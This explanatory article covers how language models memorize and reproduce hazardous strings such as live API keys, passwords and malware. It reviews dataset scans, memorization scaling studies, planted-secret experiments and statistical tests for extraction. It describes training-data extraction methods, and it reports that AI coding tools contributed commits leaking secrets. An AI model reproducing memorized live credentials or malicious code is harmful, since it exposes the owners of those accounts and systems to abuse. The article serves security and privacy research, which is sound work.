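# Verbatim recall of memorized hazardous strings and code by language models

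## What is a hazardous string, and how does a model come to have seen one?

Large language models are programs that learn to write text, including computer code, by training on very large collections of text written by people. Most of what they write is newly worded, but occasionally a model reproduces a passage of its training data exactly, which researchers call verbatim recall. Reproducing a passage from a novel raises copyright concerns, and reproducing one from a private letter raises privacy concerns. Some text that people put online is also dangerous in itself, such as a password that still works, the source code of a virus, or the address of a fraudster's server. A hazardous string is a sequence of characters that can do harm when someone reproduces it exactly.

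A model can recall such a string only if the string was in its training data and the model stored it. There is plenty of evidence for the first condition, mostly from security companies that have scanned the public collections developers draw from. Whether a model stored a string is much harder to establish, and counts of exposed strings provide little evidence of it.

### How a model produces and stores text

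Before training, software splits all text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Llama 1, a model family from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). The software usually keeps a common word as a single token but splits a random key into many short fragments.

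During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token a little more probable. This step is repeated over trillions of tokens, and it works the same way whether the token is a comma or part of someone's password.

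A person gives the trained model a prompt, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most probable ones. The chosen token is added to the end of the prompt, and the process repeats.

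Any given string therefore has a definite probability of coming out after a given prompt. This generation probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(string | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

for a string of T tokens. The product shrinks fast. If every token of a 50-token string has a probability of 0.99, sampling produces the whole string about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token it does so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 about once in 10^15. A long exact string is likely only when the model is close to certain at nearly every step.

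A model has memorized a training sequence if it has stored that particular sequence. The sign of memorization is a higher probability for the sequence than its general predictability explains. Continuing "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" is not evidence of memorization, because a model can predict the next word from the general pattern.

Extraction means getting a model to output training text that it has memorized. Testers usually split a training sequence into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, and check whether it continues with the suffix. For the first sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, the prefix could be "In my younger and more vulnerable years my father gave me some advice" and the suffix "that I've been turning over in my mind ever since". The recall is verbatim if the continuation matches the suffix exactly, and near-verbatim if it differs in a few places, within a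 limit that the tester has stated.

Cooper and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Llama 1 with 13 billion weights, using a passage from the same novel. Greedy decoding did not produce the exact suffix. Under sampling, the exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven attempts. Three nearly identical continuations, including the exact one, had a combined probability of at least 0.3579. A tester who made one greedy attempt and required an exact match would have recorded the passage as not extracted.

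Near-verbatim copies of a novel count as recall because any reader would recognise the text. For hazardous strings, it depends on the type. Only exact copies matter for keys, since a key with one wrong character doesn't work, but near-verbatim copies of a malicious program also count because the program still runs with a variable renamed.

### The kinds of hazardous string

Secrets are strings that grant access, such as passwords, private keys, tokens, and the API keys that a program uses to identify itself to another company's service. Developers often leave them in source code, although they shouldn't. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) sort these secrets into eight classes, ranging from ordinary passwords to "generic secrets", which are random strings in no standard format. They cite the 2016 theft of data on 57 million Uber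 customers and drivers as an example of the damage. The hackers used login details that an engineer had left in a private area of GitHub, the largest host of program code.

A secret is live while it still works and revoked once its owner has cancelled it. Many strings that look like secrets never worked, because somebody made them up as placeholders for a tutorial or a test. When a model prints a string shaped like a key, the shape is therefore weak evidence that the key is real. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses SecretBench, a set of 97,479 secret-like strings from 818 public repositories (a repository is the store of files for one software project). SecretBench's makers labelled every string by hand, with the surrounding code in view, and accepted 15,084 as real, or about 15%. Private keys and API keys made up two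 thirds of those, and 150 were passwords.

Malicious code, such as ransomware, is written to do damage, while exploit code takes advantage of a particular flaw in other software. Malicious web addresses lead to servers that distribute malware or imitate legitimate pages, such as a bank's login page, and fraudsters can plant these addresses in fake documentation for web crawlers to collect. Like a secret, an address can do harm only while a server still responds to it.

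Signatures, the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise malware, are unusual among hazardous strings because the pattern by itself usually does nothing. But a scanner may block any file that contains it, including a harmless one. For example, in *One parquet file of my dataset was marked unsafe*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face (a site where developers share models and datasets), a user reports that the free virus scanner ClamAV had flagged three files of a dataset as a known trojan. The user's own scan of one of them, with 8.7 million signatures loaded, found nothing. But the log of that scan shows 0.00 MB of data scanned, so the program may have skipped the file.

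### What only memory can produce

A model can produce a random key only by recalling it, but a model that can program may write a malicious program it has never seen.

If each character of a 32-character key is drawn at random from the 26 lowercase letters, the 26 capitals and the ten digits, there are 62^32 possible keys, or about 2 × 10^57. Even if a million live keys shared this format, a single random guess would match one of them with a probability of about 4 × 10^-52. A model can't improve these odds by learning a pattern, because random strings have none. So if a model prints a live key that neither the prompt nor a search tool supplied, the model must have stored it.

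This argument holds only for strings that are random and long enough. Eight characters over the same 62 symbols allow about 2 × 10^14 combinations, and the same machine could try them all in two and a half days. Passwords people make up are even more predictable. Many API keys begin with fixed characters that identify the service, so only the random remainder counts towards the calculation.

The inference is weaker for programs. There are many ways to write software that encrypts a victim's files, and a model may produce a version that matches no file in its training data. Such a model has a generated capability, meaning that it can write working code that is not a copy of code seen in training. An exact match with a long and distinctive known program still suggests that the model memorized it. But output without a match is not necessarily safe, and deleting the known program from the training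 data may not remove the ability to write similar software. Deleting every copy of a random key, by contrast, prevents a model trained on that data from recalling the key. Web addresses fall between programs and random keys, because many consist of ordinary words that a model could combine without having seen the address.

### Live secrets in web data

The best-known count of secrets in training material comes from Truffle Security, a company that sells secret scanning. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes the company's scan of the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many developers draw on for training data. The archive held 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Truffle's software searched it for secrets, tried each candidate on the service it belonged to, and counted only those the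 service accepted.

That left 11,908 live secrets. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or roughly one page in a thousand, and 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. A single key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 of the secrets were keys for the mailing service Mailchimp, which developers had written directly into page code that any visitor can read.

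Truffle has an interest in reporting large numbers, but whether a key works can be tested directly, and the company's scanner is open source. If anything, the count is low, since Leon notes that far more strings in the archive looked like secrets but went unverified. The scan does not establish the title's claim about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl data, but its actual training set is private, and Truffle scanned the public archive. The scan also did not test whether any model could recall these keys, so it shows exposure but not memorization. Leon's own concern is that models learn to write keys into code, and a dead key in the training data is as bad an example of this as a live one.

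A later and much bigger scan by Truffle shows that secrets collected by crawlers can end up in public training datasets. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the scan found 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. This too is probably an undercount, because only about 670,000 of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories finished without errors. The Stack, a large collection of public code, and its offshoots contained 51,571 of the live credentials. Dolma, a family of text collections from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 28,110.

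Copying accounts for much of the spread. Developers build new datasets by filtering and mixing old ones, which can carry over any keys the old ones held. Ayrey found 44% of the live keys in more than one dataset and 19,380 of them in ten or more. Somebody had pasted one key into a conversation with ChatGPT. A public collection of chat logs included that conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. This repetition matters for recall because models memorize repeated text more readily. Ayrey also writes that leaked keys end up "folded into model weights", but the scan covered datasets, not models, so it gives no evidence for that claim.

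### Secrets and malware in public code

Public code is the richer source of secrets, and the number it contains is growing. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets to public GitHub projects in 2025, 34% more than the year before and up from 11 million in 2021. GitGuardian, whose business, like Truffle's, depends on this problem, scanned 1.94 billion commits (a commit is one saved set of changes). Part of the rise is associated with AI coding tools. Over the year, 3.2% of the commits co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits, although the two rates were nearly equal by December. GitGuardian holds the developers who approve the commits responsible.

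GitGuardian's figures are not directly comparable with Truffle's. GitGuardian counts every string its detectors identify as a secret, whether or not it still works, while Truffle counts only those that successfully log in. For many kinds of secret, no automatic check exists.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives a count by that stricter measure for the third version of The Stack, a snapshot of 224 million GitHub repositories made for training models. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that trained models on earlier versions. The crawl for the third version ended on 7 August 2025. When Truffle tested the credentials in it in late July 2026, 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

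That figure, however, is for the raw corpus. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the raw file contents are unredacted and may include credentials. A second version, meant for training, comes from 173 million repositories and has about 4.9 trillion tokens. Software replaced the keys and passwords it detected in that version with neutral markers, but Hugging Face cautions that the detection is imperfect. A developer who starts from the raw files gets all 543,699, but how many remain in the training version is unknown.

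Most owners do not cancel leaked keys within days, so a model could recall keys that still work even though building and releasing it takes months. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found 64% of them still valid in January 2026. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service still worked when Truffle retested them in August 2026.

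The evidence for malware is thinner. The most informative count is in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Lozhkov, Li and colleagues ran ClamAV over the training files for StarCoder2, a family of open code models, and removed 59,442 files that matched a signature. That is 0.009% of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. Plain text, HTML and JavaScript files were flagged most often. A single signature for Visual Basic scripts accounted for 11,876 detections, and two of the ten most frequent signatures were for spam.

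So not all of the 59,442 files are viruses. Some are probably web pages that an attacker tampered with, or junk mail saved in a repository. The count could also be too low, because signatures match only known patterns and miss readable source code that no scanner company has catalogued. Lozhkov and colleagues also scanned only source code, notebooks and GitHub discussions. They left out documentation and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which can also contain working exploit code.

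Developers of code models have acknowledged that their training data may still contain malicious code. In *StarCoder* (2023), Li and colleagues warned that The Stack might contain undetected malicious code and that their model might be able to generate malware. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of models from IBM, describes a ClamAV malware scan like the one for StarCoder2. Hugging Face repeats the warning about malicious code for the third version of The Stack, and its account of how it prepared the data mentions no malware scan.

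## Which strings does a model memorize?

The language models tested so far reproduce only a small share of their training text exactly. That share depends on the model's size, how often the text occurs in the training data, how much of it the tester supplies as a prompt, and when in training it appeared. Most measurements use ordinary prose and code. Only a few studies use random strings that resemble keys, so some claims about secrets are inferences.

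### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. GPT-Neo's training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, was public, so they could take prefixes directly from it. They counted a sequence as extractable if greedy decoding continued the prefix with exactly the 50 tokens (about 25 words) that followed it in the Pile.

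They found three log-linear relationships. The extractable share rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of model size, of the number of repetitions, or of prompt length:

share ≈ a + b × log₁₀(x)

Each tenfold increase in x therefore adds the same number of percentage points. For model size, it adds 19 points, so doubling the number of weights adds about 6. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the test sequences when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

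Larger models are also better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether guessing explained the effect of size. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Guessing therefore accounts for only a small part of GPT-Neo's score.

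These percentages are far higher than the rates for typical text because the researchers chose many repeated sequences. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model completed the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, the smallest 4%, and GPT-2 2%.

A model may have memorized a key but not produce it until someone supplies a long stretch of the surrounding file. This limits the harm, because a person who has that file usually has the key already. But a tester who tries only short prompts will miss such keys.

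*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, a 2026 comparison of the Pythia, OLMo and StarCoder families, also reports that memorization rises nearly log-linearly with model size. StarCoder, the code family, had the highest memorization rate, at nearly 10%.

These trends hold within a family of models but not across families. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family from Meta whose training data overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights recalled less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and the researchers could not tell which change mattered. The size of a current model is therefore not enough to work out how much it has memorized.

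### Corpus size and the order of training

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied both the size of the training corpus and the number of repetitions. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted texts such as book passages and made-up biographies into the training data, each between zero and 256 times. They assigned the number of copies at random, so the differences in recall cannot come from some texts being easier to memorize than others.

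Given the same number of copies of a text, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. The 8-billion-weight models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues illustrate the effect of corpus size with a password, but they inserted no passwords into the training data. The closest thing they inserted was a random identifier in each made-up biography. The models memorized these identifiers differently from most other details, and a model could recall one fact from a biography and miss another.

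A larger corpus dilutes a secret only if the number of copies does not grow as fast as the corpus. Some keys, like the Walk Score key in Common Crawl, spread along with the web pages that contain them, so a larger crawl may contain roughly proportionally more copies.

Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Intermediate versions of the models showed that memorization of these texts faded once the copies stopped. Inserting the texts only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run.

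However, a late position does not always strengthen recall. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted canaries (random strings whose recall a tester can measure) in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each canary was a four-digit code, and the researchers measured where the model ranked the right code among all 10,000 possibilities.

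With eight appearances per code, the effect of when a code appeared depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When the rate stayed constant, the typical code ranked about 780th if it appeared early in training, 23rd if it appeared in the middle and first if it appeared late. When the rate shrank towards the end of training, as it often does in practice, early codes ranked about 23rd and late ones about 4,000th, which is close to chance. A model may therefore retain very little of a string it sees when the training steps are tiny.

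### How memorization forms and fades

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined why models forget some strings and retain others. The researchers used the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They compared memorized sequences that occurred more than five times in the data with those that occurred five times or fewer. Each group had a control group of about equally frequent sequences that the finished model had not memorized.

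Memorization began early in training. In the version with 1 billion weights, the frequent memorized sequences became more probable than their controls by step 256 of 143,000, and the rare ones by step 1,000. By step 10,000, greedy decoding picked the right token more than 80% of the time in memorized sequences, almost twice as often as in the controls. Complete verbatim recall often came later, because it requires every token to be correct.

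To explain these paths, Eichin and colleagues tracked each sequence's loss, a number that falls as the model gives the sequence a higher probability. They split each change in the loss into contributions from the different texts in a training step:

contribution to loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × cos θ)

Sensitivity is how much the sequence's loss changes when the weights change. The update is the change that one training text makes to the weights, and θ is the angle between that change and the direction that would lower the sequence's loss fastest. The text makes the sequence more probable if cos θ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If cos θ is near zero, the text has little effect on the sequence.

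The effect of a sequence's own appearances had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls, so each appearance reinforced a memorized sequence more than a control. The effect of the rest of the training data had a negative cosine for the frequent memorized sequences, which means that other training kept erasing them and each new copy restored them. For the rare memorized sequences this cosine was close to zero, so they stayed memorized with few copies because other training hardly disturbed them.

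This could also explain why the early texts in the Hubble models disappeared. The erasing effect was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they retain more. Results are mixed on whether larger models also memorize faster. Eichin and colleagues did not find that they do, but the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it.

The mechanism may not carry over to secrets. The researchers used only 32 sequences per group, left out code, and estimated the updates by simulating them at saved checkpoints. They also could not reproduce the recall of 10% to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized. They suspect that tiny numerical differences between computers are the cause, in which case the hardware can affect whether a model passes an exact-match test.

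### What code models retain

The best-known figure for code comes from *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024), which extracted 47% of its samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a model with 16 billion weights that Salesforce trained on Python. The samples were 1,000 passages preselected as potentially extractable, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of its training code the model can recite. All the passages came from files with at least five copies on GitHub, and a smaller CodeGen model had already completed each one correctly from a prompt twice as long as the 16B model's.

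On the same 1,000 passages, the version with 350 million weights scored 10%. A 16-billion-weight version that had not yet had its extra training on Python scored 30%, so that training raised recall considerably.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also manually sorted the passages by type of content. Models recalled "data carriers", such as dictionaries and other blocks of stored values, more readily than program logic. The largest model recalled 69% of the data carriers and 44% of the logic, while the smallest CodeGen-Mono model recalled 38% and 6%. The researchers suggest that dense data has few patterns to learn, so models memorize it instead. Developers often keep settings and credentials in data carriers. One of the passages contained API keys, though it was also easy to find with a search engine.

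Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, repeated the exercise with StarCoder2, using 1,000 Java passages that had more than three copies in the training data. The version with 15 billion weights completed 54.9% of the passages when given the longest prompts, and 23.5% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 other Java files.

They also sorted the passages by content. With shorter prompts, the same model completed these shares of each kind:

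| Kind of content | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data carriers | 81.1% | 28.7% |
| Licence text | 75.8% | 12.1% |
| Program logic | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| Documentation | 30.1% | 9.2% |
| Tests | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Recall fell most for licences. A likely reason is that the new files came from projects with types of licence that StarCoder2's developers had excluded, so the model was learning competing versions of the same sort of text. Data carriers remained the easiest to extract, although their recall fell by about two thirds, compared with just over half for program logic. The figure for tests is based on four passages out of 50.

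Fine-tuning also makes a model memorize new passages. Salerno and colleagues measured what share of passages from the new files the 15-billion-weight model could complete before fine-tuning and after three rounds of training on the data. The share rose by 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once in the data, 28 for those that occurred twice and 42 for those that occurred three times. Because each round covered all the data, the model trained three times even on the passages that occurred once.

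In the study's breakdown, smaller models leak more of their fine-tuning data only for passages with more than three copies, where the 3-billion-weight model gained 37 points and the largest model gained 31. The largest model gained more for passages with one, two or three copies. The study still concludes that smaller models leak more, which would reverse the usual effect of size.

### Random keys

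*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a model can memorize random keys. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used fine-tuning to plant random keys of different lengths in Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. They then compared the model's greedy output with each key.

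In the best runs, models reproduced keys of up to 100 characters in full. They matched at most 59 characters of the 1,000-character key and at most 24 of the 10,000-character key. The paper's results table does not support the claim in its introduction that sequences of up to 10,000 characters can be reproduced verbatim. Most real keys are shorter than 100 characters, so the results for shorter keys matter most for secrets.

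Lin and colleagues argue that sampling could still produce the longer keys, because the model gave their tokens high probabilities. In the best run with the 1,000-character key, the average probability was about 0.89 per token. Even if each token covered four characters, a high estimate for random text, the model would produce the complete answer about once in two trillion attempts.

The researchers fine-tuned the models again on harmless coding examples, and afterwards no part of any key appeared in the output. StarCoder2 kept part of what it had memorized after its fine-tuning. The two results are hard to compare, because the planted keys were memorized during a brief round of fine-tuning, while StarCoder2 memorized its passages during its original training. The Gemini Nano result doesn't show that fine-tuning would remove a key that a model had learned from thousands of web pages.

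Deliberate planting also shows only that a model can store a random key, not that it would memorize one from a single web page. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested single exposures in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by inserting new passages once into the continued training of Pythia models. At its best, the 6.9-billion-weight model could then recite about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage. It could recite about five when the researchers had shuffled the passage's tokens. Each training step also included fewer other texts than in Pythia's original training, which made memorization easier. A random key is usually longer than five tokens, so a model of this size would rarely memorize one from a single exposure.

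Larger or better-trained models may need fewer repetitions to memorize a string. Huang and colleagues found that later versions of a model memorized longer stretches of text than earlier ones, even when the text was shuffled. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy offer a possible reason in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026). They trained small models only on random 100-bit strings. The number of bits a model could store grew in proportion to its number of weights, at roughly half a bit to one bit per weight, and larger models needed fewer repetitions.

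When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest of the simplest models, with 57 million weights, learned some new strings from a single exposure.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a 100-bit string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, with the true preceding bits supplied each time. Ten bits could still be wrong, so that result does not amount to verbatim recall. Web data contains many random identifiers that could give a language model similar practice, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

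### Rare strings and the limits of counting

Language models recall some sequences that seem to occur only a few times in their training data. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that Pythia models memorized into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six copies, reconstruction covers text that follows a simple pattern, such as a list of rising numbers, and recollection covers everything else. Recollection made up 4.5% of memorized sequences in the model with 70 million weights and 11.3% in the one with 12 billion, so rare text accounts for a larger share of what larger models recall.

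Some strings only appear to be memorized. Huang and colleagues inspected the rarest sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had apparently memorized. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt. Another fifth were slight variants of other texts, with different spacing or punctuation, and the rest followed a pattern or combined common phrases. In some cases, the model could already write the sequence before it appeared in training.

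A model can seem to have memorized a random key from a single copy because the copies were undercounted. If the same key is in a hundred different files, a search for one exact passage around it may find only one copy, even though the key appeared in the training data a hundred times. Some rare strings may also stay memorized because training on other data doesn't overwrite them, as Eichin and colleagues found for ordinary text.

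Models sometimes fail to reproduce even frequent strings. Carlini and colleagues found sequences with thousands of copies that their largest model did not reproduce exactly. Many of its attempts differed only in characters that did not affect the meaning. Errors that small can make a key unusable, although they matter little in a licence.

The text around a secret can affect recall more than the number of copies does. In the OpenAI experiments, the model always learned to write the planted code in its answer, but in some runs the code was also visible in the input, so the model could copy it instead of memorizing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues then hid the code and tested recall. After 64 appearances with the code visible, the typical code ranked below 4,300th out of 10,000, which is little better than chance. When the code had never been visible in the input, the typical code ranked first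 after 16 appearances.

That result applies to fine-tuning, where the model is trained only to predict the answer. In the original training, a model has to predict all of the text, including the first appearance of a key in a file. Copying could help only with later appearances in the same file.

Other secrets in the training data can also affect how well a model memorizes a given one. When every planted code appeared four times, the typical code ranked about 970th. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed in codes that appeared more often, the typical code with four appearances ranked first. Wei and colleagues found little such interference in their Hubble models, but they tested for it between different kinds of text, such as biographies and test questions, not between secrets.

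## How can recall be told apart from prediction or copying?

A model can output a string from its training data without having memorized it. The string may have been in the prompt, or it may be so predictable that any capable model would write it. An exact match proves little until a tester rules out both explanations. The most systematic way to rule them out is to run the same test on text the model cannot have seen.

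### Copying from the prompt

The simplest case of copying is a prompt that asks the model to repeat something. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a 32-billion-weight chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them word for word. The model exactly reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from entries newer than that data, so the first figure alone is not evidence of memorization.

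A prompt can also leak text indirectly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The prompt for each passage of a few hundred words contained a plot summary about half as long. The researchers collected 100 outputs per passage and counted every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book.

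Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this procedure cannot separate memorization from coincidence. Five-word phrases are often commonplace, and the summaries supplied the characters, the order of events and many distinctive words. The researchers discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary. They also did not run the procedure on books the models had never seen, so it is unknown how much of the 85–90% is due to memorization. Cooper accepts the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction.

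Coding assistants read files from the developer's project. If one of those files contains a key, the assistant can print the key without having memorized it. Anyone testing for memorized secrets therefore has to search everything the model received for the key, including files and search results that the software added to the prompt.

### Predictable text

A model that starts counting from 1 to 100 will probably finish correctly, whether or not that exact list was in its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), the first study to do so, describes this problem. Many of the outputs its method ranked as likely memorized were number sequences or phrases repeated over and over. The researchers filtered these out by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, or with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text.

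A long match is some evidence of recall. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens before they call it extraction, and coincidental matches of that length are rare in ordinary prose. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on invented documents written in the style of web pages. The models almost never produced the last 50 tokens of a document they had not been trained on, but they learned to do so for documents they were trained on repeatedly.

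Recall and prediction can also mix within a single string. Huang and colleagues found that only some tokens of a memorized sequence depended on the prompt features that triggered recall. Ordinary prediction supplied the rest. In a line of code that contains a password, for example, a model may predict the variable name and quotation marks and recall only the password. A tester who scores the whole line also gives credit for the parts the model predicted.

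### The matched comparison

As a general solution, Cooper and colleagues propose measuring how predictable a given kind of text is, using examples the model cannot have memorized, and then checking whether the string under test is more predictable.

The tester starts with a candidate string that was or may have been in the training data, and a set of control strings. The controls should match the candidate in type of source, format and length. The tester then scores the candidate and every control using the same model, decoding rule and method of choosing prompts.

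Testers usually score a string by the probability that the model will generate it. They can calculate this by feeding the model the correct string and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce the string by chance.

The next step is to count how many of the N controls score at least as high as the candidate:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

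With 5,000 controls, the conformal p-value is 4/5,001, or about 0.08%, if three controls match or beat the candidate's score. If none do, it is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, which is the lowest possible value however high the candidate scores.

Before looking at any scores, the tester also sets a limit on the rate of false positives, which are claims of memorization about strings that were not in the training data. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, and the tester claims memorization only if the candidate scores above it.

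If the candidate was not in the training data and the controls are well matched, its score is one more draw from the same distribution as theirs, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores. The chance that it lands in the top five, which would be a false positive, is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make false positives rarer.

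The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of controls that a tester might have drawn, but any particular set can produce a threshold that is a little too low or too high. In the example, the true false-positive rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets.

The guarantee also covers only one string at a time. Someone who tests 5,000 strings that were never in the training data should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5%, a tester with 5,000 controls could check at most 250 strings. This limit matters when searching for secrets, because a scan can turn up thousands of possible keys. Less demanding statistical corrections limit the expected share of false claims in a list, but Cooper and colleagues did not test them.

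The test does not measure how many memorized strings it misses. The model may still have memorized a string that scores below the threshold, and another prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

Other tests keep the text fixed and change the model. Carlini and colleagues did a simple version of this when they compared GPT-Neo with GPT-2. More elaborate versions train many models, some with a given text and some without it, and compare their scores on that text. This avoids having to find matched text, but it takes a lot of compute, and the comparison models have to be trained in the same way as the model under test.

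### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied their method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no chat training. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, all in the model's public training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens long.

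| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share memorized at that rate, after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags text the model cannot have memorized. For 10-token suffixes, this is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction is not evidence of memorization. The comparison does not show which passages make up that quarter.

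For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one of 5,000 controls, and that one contained text from before 2024. The calculation adds one to both counts, so the floor is 2/5,001, or 0.04%. Long matches in this kind of text are therefore strong evidence of memorization.

Greedy decoding shows only whether a model reproduces a passage, not how likely it is to do so. A tester who can see a commercial model's outputs but not its probabilities has much the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues used the probabilities to set a separate threshold for each suffix length. Ten-token suffixes are often so predictable that a training passage stood out from the controls only if the model was almost certain to produce it. At 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 110,000 was enough. Longer suffixes therefore revealed more memorization, even though the model reproduced them less often.

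A string can count as memorized even if it is very unlikely to appear in any one output, so the number of attempts a tester or attacker can make is a separate question.

Larger models still showed more memorization after this correction. In a variant of the experiment that sampled from all possible tokens, the memorized share of 50-token suffixes was 7.62% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, 9.08% with 13 billion and 11.38% with 32 billion, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But at the stricter rate of 0.1%, the two larger models both had a share of about 3.7%.

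### Bad controls

The false-positive guarantee depends on the controls, some of which may have been in the training data after all. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, because new entries often reuse old material. Most of the 12 had very high scores, which raised the threshold and hid real memorization. With the threshold set at the highest control score, the strictest possible setting, removing all 12 increased the share of 50-token suffixes identified as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

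Controls can also be less predictable than the candidates for reasons unrelated to training. The threshold is then too low, and the test's false positive rate is higher than stated. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how easily this happens. The study used OLMo 2 and Pythia models because a public index can count how often any sentence occurs in their training data.

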